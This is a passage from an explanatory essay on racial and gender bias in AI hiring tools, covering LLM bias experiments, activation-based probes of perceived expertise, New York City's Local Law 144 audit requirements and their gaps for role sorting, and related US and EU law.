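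To find out how much the stated race mattered, Kitahara and Yamaguchi had the models play job seekers and rate their interest in the jobs. When the prompt left race unspecified, interest was 0.73 points lower under the cultural-fit wording. When the prompt stated a race, the drop was 0.68 for white job seekers, 1.08 for Asian, 1.25 for Hispanic and 1.60 for Black ones. The label therefore added about 0.87 points to the drop for Black job seekers and almost nothing for white ones. This is good evidence that the label caused the differences between groups when models played job seekers, but the researchers did not repeat the test with models acting as recruiters.

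The recruiter prompts gave no qualifications, so the stated race or gender was almost the only information the model had about the candidate. The effects are probably smaller on full applications because, as with statistical discrimination by coaches, group membership may matter less when there is better information about the individual. The models also rated how well a job suited the candidate rather than how well the candidate suited the job, so a low score might reflect a prediction that a Black candidate would be unhappy at that company. Acting on that prediction would still steer the candidate away from a job because of race. Companies can check for this by testing the system with their own advertisements before publishing them.

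### Signals inside the model

Developers can train a model to avoid biased words in its output. An LLM also produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes a text. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, used activations to look for group differences that a paired test of the answers might miss.

They wrote sentences for experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and others for beginners. They averaged the model's activations for each set and subtracted the beginner average from the expert average. The result is a direction, *e*, that separates the two. For any new text with activations *h*, the expertise score is

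*E* = (*h* · *e*) ÷ (length of *e*).

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. If *e* were just (3, 4), its length would be 5, and activations of (2, 1) would score (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) ÷ 5 = 2. A higher score means the activations lie further in the expert direction.

Fuentes and Mueller checked that the direction matters by adding multiples of *e* to the activations or subtracting them. Adding *e* made the models answer work questions in more complex language, and subtracting it made the language simpler. In a hiring test, the small model Gemma-2-2B normally accepted 49.6% of candidates, but it accepted 74.6% when they added *e* and 24.8% when they subtracted it. The larger Gemma-2-9B normally accepted 78.4%. Adding *e* didn't change that share, but subtracting it lowered the share to 52.7%.

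Researchers asked three models questions from 20 occupations and added a statement about the user, such as "For reference, I'm a woman". The models' internal scores for user expertise differed between racial and gender groups, while the reading level of the answers mostly did not. The differences didn't follow one stereotype. In Gemma-2-2B, white and Black users scored above Hispanic and Asian users, whereas in Gemma-2-9B, Black, Hispanic and low-income users scored high. Stating a relevant occupation generally reduced the gaps. Income also affected the reading level of the answers, so that bias could be detected from the text alone.

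These results show that a model's internal signals can differ between groups even when one measure of its answers does not. But reading level is a narrow measure, and two equally complex answers could still differ in tone or advice. Fuentes and Mueller suggest that the internal differences could show up in answers after further training or in response to unusual prompts, but they did not test this.

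The evidence about decisions is much weaker. Fuentes and Mueller write that internal signals also differed between groups in the hiring test, but their detailed results show no significant difference in either hiring rates or expertise scores. The hiring result isn't strong evidence of fairness either, because the test used only 111 résumés under different names. If the answers differed in 6% of pairs, the smallest gap it would probably detect is about

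2.8 × √(0.06 ÷ 111) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points.

It would probably have missed a gap like the one of about 2 points that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo.

The experiments that changed the activations don't settle the question either. In the main tests, the researchers added five times the average difference between expert and beginner sentences, or subtracted five or ten times that difference. A change that large can affect an answer even if the much smaller difference between two names does not. Models also don't always base hiring decisions on the expertise score. Llama-3-8B tended to give higher expertise scores to the candidates it rejected, and changing its activations along the directions for adaptability and collaboration affected its decisions.

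An auditor who can access a model's activations could run a more relevant test. The auditor would measure how much changing the name moves the expertise score for the same résumé and role, then shift the activations by only that amount and count how many decisions change. Most commercial models that companies use over the internet don't provide access to their activations, so auditors of those models have to rely on the scores, the role assignments and the written reasons.

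## What hiring audit laws would and would not catch

Most of the tests described so far are voluntary. New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known law requiring employers to audit hiring software for bias, but they can comply without learning who gets which role. An audit that satisfies the law may detect stacking, depending mainly on one clause and on whether the software assigns roles before or after hiring.

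### What New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. The law applies if the job is based at least partly at an office in the city, if a fully remote job is attached to such an office, or if the employment agency using the tool is in the city. The fine is up to $500 for the first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use without an audit is a separate violation. The employer, not the tool's vendor, must make sure the audit happens.

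Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule*, the law covers a tool only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions, including a person's. A company that gives equal weight to a software score, an interview and a reference therefore doesn't need an audit.

If a tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If it scores them, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median of everyone assessed, and divides it by the highest group's scoring rate. Both calculations are done by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

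Combining sex with race or ethnicity can change the impact ratio a lot. In the rule's invented example of a tool that scores "culture fit", 44.7% of women and 54.3% of men score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. But the rates are 25% for Asian women and 75% for Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. The example includes only 12 Asian women, though, and if two more of them had scored above the median, the ratio would have been 0.56.

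The scoring rate also has a weakness, because it uses the median as its cutoff and few employers hire everyone in the top half. Suppose a tool scores 100 people from group A and 100 from group B, and 50 from each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the company interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them come from group A, the selection rates are 16% for group A and 4% for group B, a ratio of 0.25. The audit would meet the legal requirements but would not detect this disparity.

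### When software sorts people into groups

An audit under one of the rule's provisions could detect stacking. If a tool classifies candidates, or employees being considered for promotion, into "specified groups" (the rule's example is "leadership styles"), the auditor must do all the selection-rate calculations for each of those groups. The rule also counts the share of people assigned a classification as a selection rate, so the requirement applies even if the tool rejects nobody.

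Job roles seem to count as classifications under the rule, which includes sorting people by skill or aptitude. A tool sorts people this way when it marks some applicants as future team leads and others as field staff. On this reading, the law requires a table of roles by race, the kind sports researchers had to compile themselves.

An employer could argue for a narrower reading by saying that its software only recommends people for a role, since the rule lists recommendations separately from categorizations. That argument is weak if every applicant ends up with a role. A more serious gap is that the clause applies only to tools that select or classify, and the part of the rule on scoring tools has no equivalent. If the software gives each applicant a lead score and a field score, and a manager assigns whichever role scored higher, it is unclear whether the auditor has to report the two scores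 separately or count the resulting roles.

One of the rule's sample tables shows a tool that selects people for interviews, and the other shows the culture-fit scores. Neither shows what an audit of a tool that sorts people into groups should look like.

### Equal acceptance, unequal roles

Suppose 200 Black and 200 white people apply to a company whose software decides whom to accept and which role each person gets. As in the earlier football table, the last column shows which group has the lower rate.

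| | Black applicants (200) | White applicants (200) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 100 (50%) | 100 (50%) | 1.0 |
| Lead role | 20 (10%) | 60 (30%) | 0.33 (Black) |
| Field role | 80 (40%) | 40 (20%) | 0.5 (white) |

An audit of acceptance would report only the first row, which looks perfect. But among the people accepted, the index of dissimilarity is 0.40, about the same as for Black and white players across NFL positions.

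An audit that follows the classification clause would also report the other two rows. Both ratios are well below 0.8, but each is low for a different group. The calculation counts assignment to a field role as being "selected", just as it does for a lead role, so a reader who sees only the ratios might conclude that the software disadvantages each group once and that the two disadvantages roughly cancel out.

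To decide which ratio matters, someone has to judge what the roles are worth. If leads earn $60,000 and field staff $45,000, the Black employees average $48,000 and the white employees $54,000. If the field staff are instead salespeople who earn $70,000 with commissions, the Black employees average $68,000 and the white employees $64,000. The white employees then earn less, but they might still be better off in the long run if only leads become managers. Local Law 144 doesn't require the auditor to report pay, promotion or any other measure of a role's value.

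### Assignments after hiring

The law defines an employment decision as screening candidates for employment or employees for promotion. Software that assigns shifts, divides up daily tasks or moves people between jobs of equal rank therefore needs no audit. The law doesn't cover racial tasking at all, nor does it cover most of the team assignments that Parziale and colleagues tested.

What the audit covers also depends on timing. If the company in the example accepted its 200 people first and ran the role software a week later, it could end up with exactly the same workforce, but the required audit would cover only the first step and report a ratio of 1. The second step would need an audit only if becoming a lead counted as a "promotion", a term the rule doesn't define.

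The law covers promotion tools, but *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found no published audit devoted to one. The law doesn't cover the earliest stage of hiring. According to the City of New York, employers don't need an audit to use software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply, because those people haven't yet applied for a specific position. A tool that invites one group to apply for lead roles and another for field roles could produce stacking before any audit begins.

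Federal discrimination law covers more than the city's audit requirement. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies to the terms and conditions of a job as well as hiring. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), a police sergeant alleged that her department transferred her out of an intelligence unit because she was a woman. Her rank and pay stayed the same, but the Supreme Court held that she needed to show only some harm from the transfer, not significant harm. Assigning people to roles because of race or sex can therefore be illegal even where no law requires an audit for it.

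### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected all the audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. For 62% of the audits, they couldn't identify which job the employer used the tool for. The law doesn't require employers to publish that information, but without it readers can't compare who the tool selects for different jobs.

Even an audit that names an employer may reveal little about it. The law lets auditors combine records from several companies that use the same tool, and according to the city, the companies need not have used it for the same type of job. Opposite gaps in different jobs could then cancel out, as they did for the quarterbacks and running backs Yost and Pitts studied. Gerchick and colleagues also found that reports from different employers had many identical figures, apparently because the reports drew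 on the same analysis.

Employers can use invented test data when they don't have enough real records, and 16% of the reports did. In some cases, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit didn't test the hiring tool at all.

Two studies appear to disagree about how often the published ratios fall below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one in 53% of audits. The earlier *Null Compliance* (2024), by their account, examined 386 ratios from 13 reports and found that 96% were above 0.8. The two figures are easier to reconcile than they look, because one counts audits and the other counts ratios. With about 30 ratios per report, and a 4% chance that each is low, the chance of at least one low ratio would be

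1 − 0.96³⁰ ≈ 71%

if the ratios were independent. Many of the low ratios may involve small groups and mean little. But an employer can't accurately describe an audit as clean because nearly all of its ratios passed.

Missing information about race is a bigger problem. The city doesn't let auditors estimate race from names and addresses. This avoids estimation errors but leaves more people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits they collected reported missing race or sex information for at least some applicants.

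The rule's own example of a selection tool shows how much this can matter. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.84. It also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues' method is to assume that all the missing people belong to one group, then calculate that group's rate if the tool had rejected all of them and if it had selected all of them:

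170 ÷ (390 + 250) ≈ 26.6%

(170 + 250) ÷ (390 + 250) ≈ 65.6%.

Dividing by the white rate of 51.7% gives an impact ratio between 0.51 and 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption, under which everyone missing was Black, is very unlikely to hold. If it did, 70% of the published ratios they could check might really be below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as everyone else, the figure would be 28%, still enough to make a ratio slightly above 0.8 unreliable.

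Local Law 144 sets no passing score, so it doesn't require employers to act on a low ratio. They still have to comply with discrimination law, and a published ratio could help someone bring a case.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, the law's first two years of enforcement, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticized both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's checks on employers.

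*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that city staff reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations. The city had received only two complaints, and when the auditors made 12 test calls to report a problem, staff routed three of them correctly.

The 17 potential violations are unproven, and they don't show how many of the tools were biased, because the city's consumer agency enforces only the audit and notice requirements and refers discrimination claims to the Commission on Human Rights. Still, a missing audit is much easier to spot than a skew in who gets which role, and the city seems to have overlooked most of the missing audits and notices.

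A missing audit could mean either that the employer broke the law or that the law didn't apply. A company decides for itself whether its software carries enough weight in hiring to fall under the law, and outsiders usually can't see how it makes its decisions. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this ambiguity.

Complaints are also a poor way to find stacking. An applicant who never hears back may suspect the software, but someone hired into a field role has little reason to complain and no way of knowing that most of the white people hired that month became leads. The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. That should lead to more checks on whether audits exist, but it won't change what the audits have to count.

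### The four-fifths rule and its uncertain future

The 0.8 threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of "adverse impact". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces workplace discrimination law, has called the threshold "merely a rule of thumb", and it isn't the legal definition of discrimination.

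The four-fifths rule can mislead in both directions because it ignores sample size. If a company selects four of five applicants from one group and three of five from another, the ratio is 0.75, which fails the rule, but one different decision would have made it 1. The gap that Kline and colleagues found passes the rule, but it was strong evidence of discrimination because they sent so many applications and assigned the names randomly. An audit should therefore report a confidence interval as well as the ratio.

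The Guidelines support disparate-impact liability, which means an employer can be liable for a practice that excludes one group much more than another, even unintentionally, unless the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (June 2026) concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The department said the EEOC's approach had pressured employers into racial discrimination by making them liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent.

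Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion doesn't have the force of law. Workers can still sue over disparate impact, although employers will probably use the opinion's arguments in court.

The EEOC has also moved to withdraw its own part of the Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and that the change would not affect how other agencies use the Guidelines. The EEOC doesn't appear to have issued a final rule by early December.

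New York's calculation would survive this because the city's rule defines the impact ratio itself. The list of groups is more vulnerable because Local Law 144 takes its race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a form on which companies with at least 100 employees report their workforce to the EEOC each year. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the commission voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending that requirement. Seyfarth, a law firm, notes that companies must keep reporting until a final rule takes effect. If the form disappears, the city may have to write its own list.

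Losing the EEO-1 form would also matter because it is the closest thing the United States has to a regular national count of stacking at work. Companies have filed it since 1966, and it counts their workers by race and sex in ten broad job categories. Those categories are too broad to separate, say, a team lead from the salespeople on the team, and the form doesn't show whether software or a manager assigned the job. But it can show that a company's managers are nearly all white while its laborers are mostly Black, which a Local Law 144 audit of acceptance rates would not.

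### A lawsuit against a vendor, and Europe's postponed rules

The best-known American lawsuit over hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in federal court in California in 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time, and that the tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this.

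In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency but let Mobley argue that it acted as an agent of the employers, since they had allegedly handed part of the hiring decision to its software. In May 2025, she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling found that the software discriminates, and the second concerned age, not race.

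The agent argument could still matter for audits. Local Law 144 makes the employer responsible, not the vendor, even though the vendor knows more about the tool and has records from many customers. A vendor that could be liable would have a reason to check its tool across all its customers. But Mobley's complaint is about rejection, so even a complete victory wouldn't establish how courts should treat a tool that accepts everyone and steers them into different jobs.

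The European Union's AI Act covers this situation more directly. Its list of high-risk systems includes software used to select applicants, decide promotions, or allocate tasks based on people's behavior or personal traits. Providers of these systems will have to examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and employers will have to arrange human oversight.

Those duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, for high-risk systems in uses such as employment, and to August 2, 2028, for high-risk AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act doesn't prescribe a selection rate, an impact ratio or a public table of results. Unlike New York's law, it would regulate software that divides up work in a warehouse, but a provider could examine its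 data for bias without counting who gets which task.

### What sport's report cards changed

American sport has had regular public statistics on race for much longer. The Institute for Diversity and Ethics in Sport, at the University of Central Florida, publishes Racial and Gender Report Cards on the major leagues. These report the racial makeup of players, coaches and executives, and give each league's hiring a letter grade. Some editions also break down players by position.

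It is hard to tell whether publishing report cards changed who plays where, because every major league gets one and there is no similar ungraded league for comparison. Results also differ between sports. Black quarterbacks went from a handful of the NFL's opening-week starters to half of them, while African American catchers had disappeared from baseball's major leagues by 2020. Publication alone can't explain both outcomes. Changes in how teams value running quarterbacks, and in who learns to catch as a child, probably mattered more. The grades also mainly covered jobs off the field, so a league could improve its grade without any player changing position.

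Basketball referees provide better evidence that publicity can change behavior. A study that received wide press coverage in 2007 had found that they called relatively more fouls on players of a different race. Pope, Price and Wolfers (2018), in *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, found that this bias had continued in the seasons just before the coverage and disappeared in the seasons after it. The coverage was about one type of decision made by a small group of people, who could easily recognize themselves in it, whereas a league-wide grade puts much less pressure on any particular coach.

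A published audit of hiring software could put that kind of pressure on a particular employer or vendor, but only if people can find it and compare it with the previous year's. The city keeps no public collection of Local Law 144 audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching company websites. Some employers and auditors had posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, erasing the earlier results. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. They recommend that employers submit every audit to a central public archive and keep the old ones online. Until that happens, nobody can follow a hiring tool over time the way Marquez-Velarde et al. followed football positions over sixty years.
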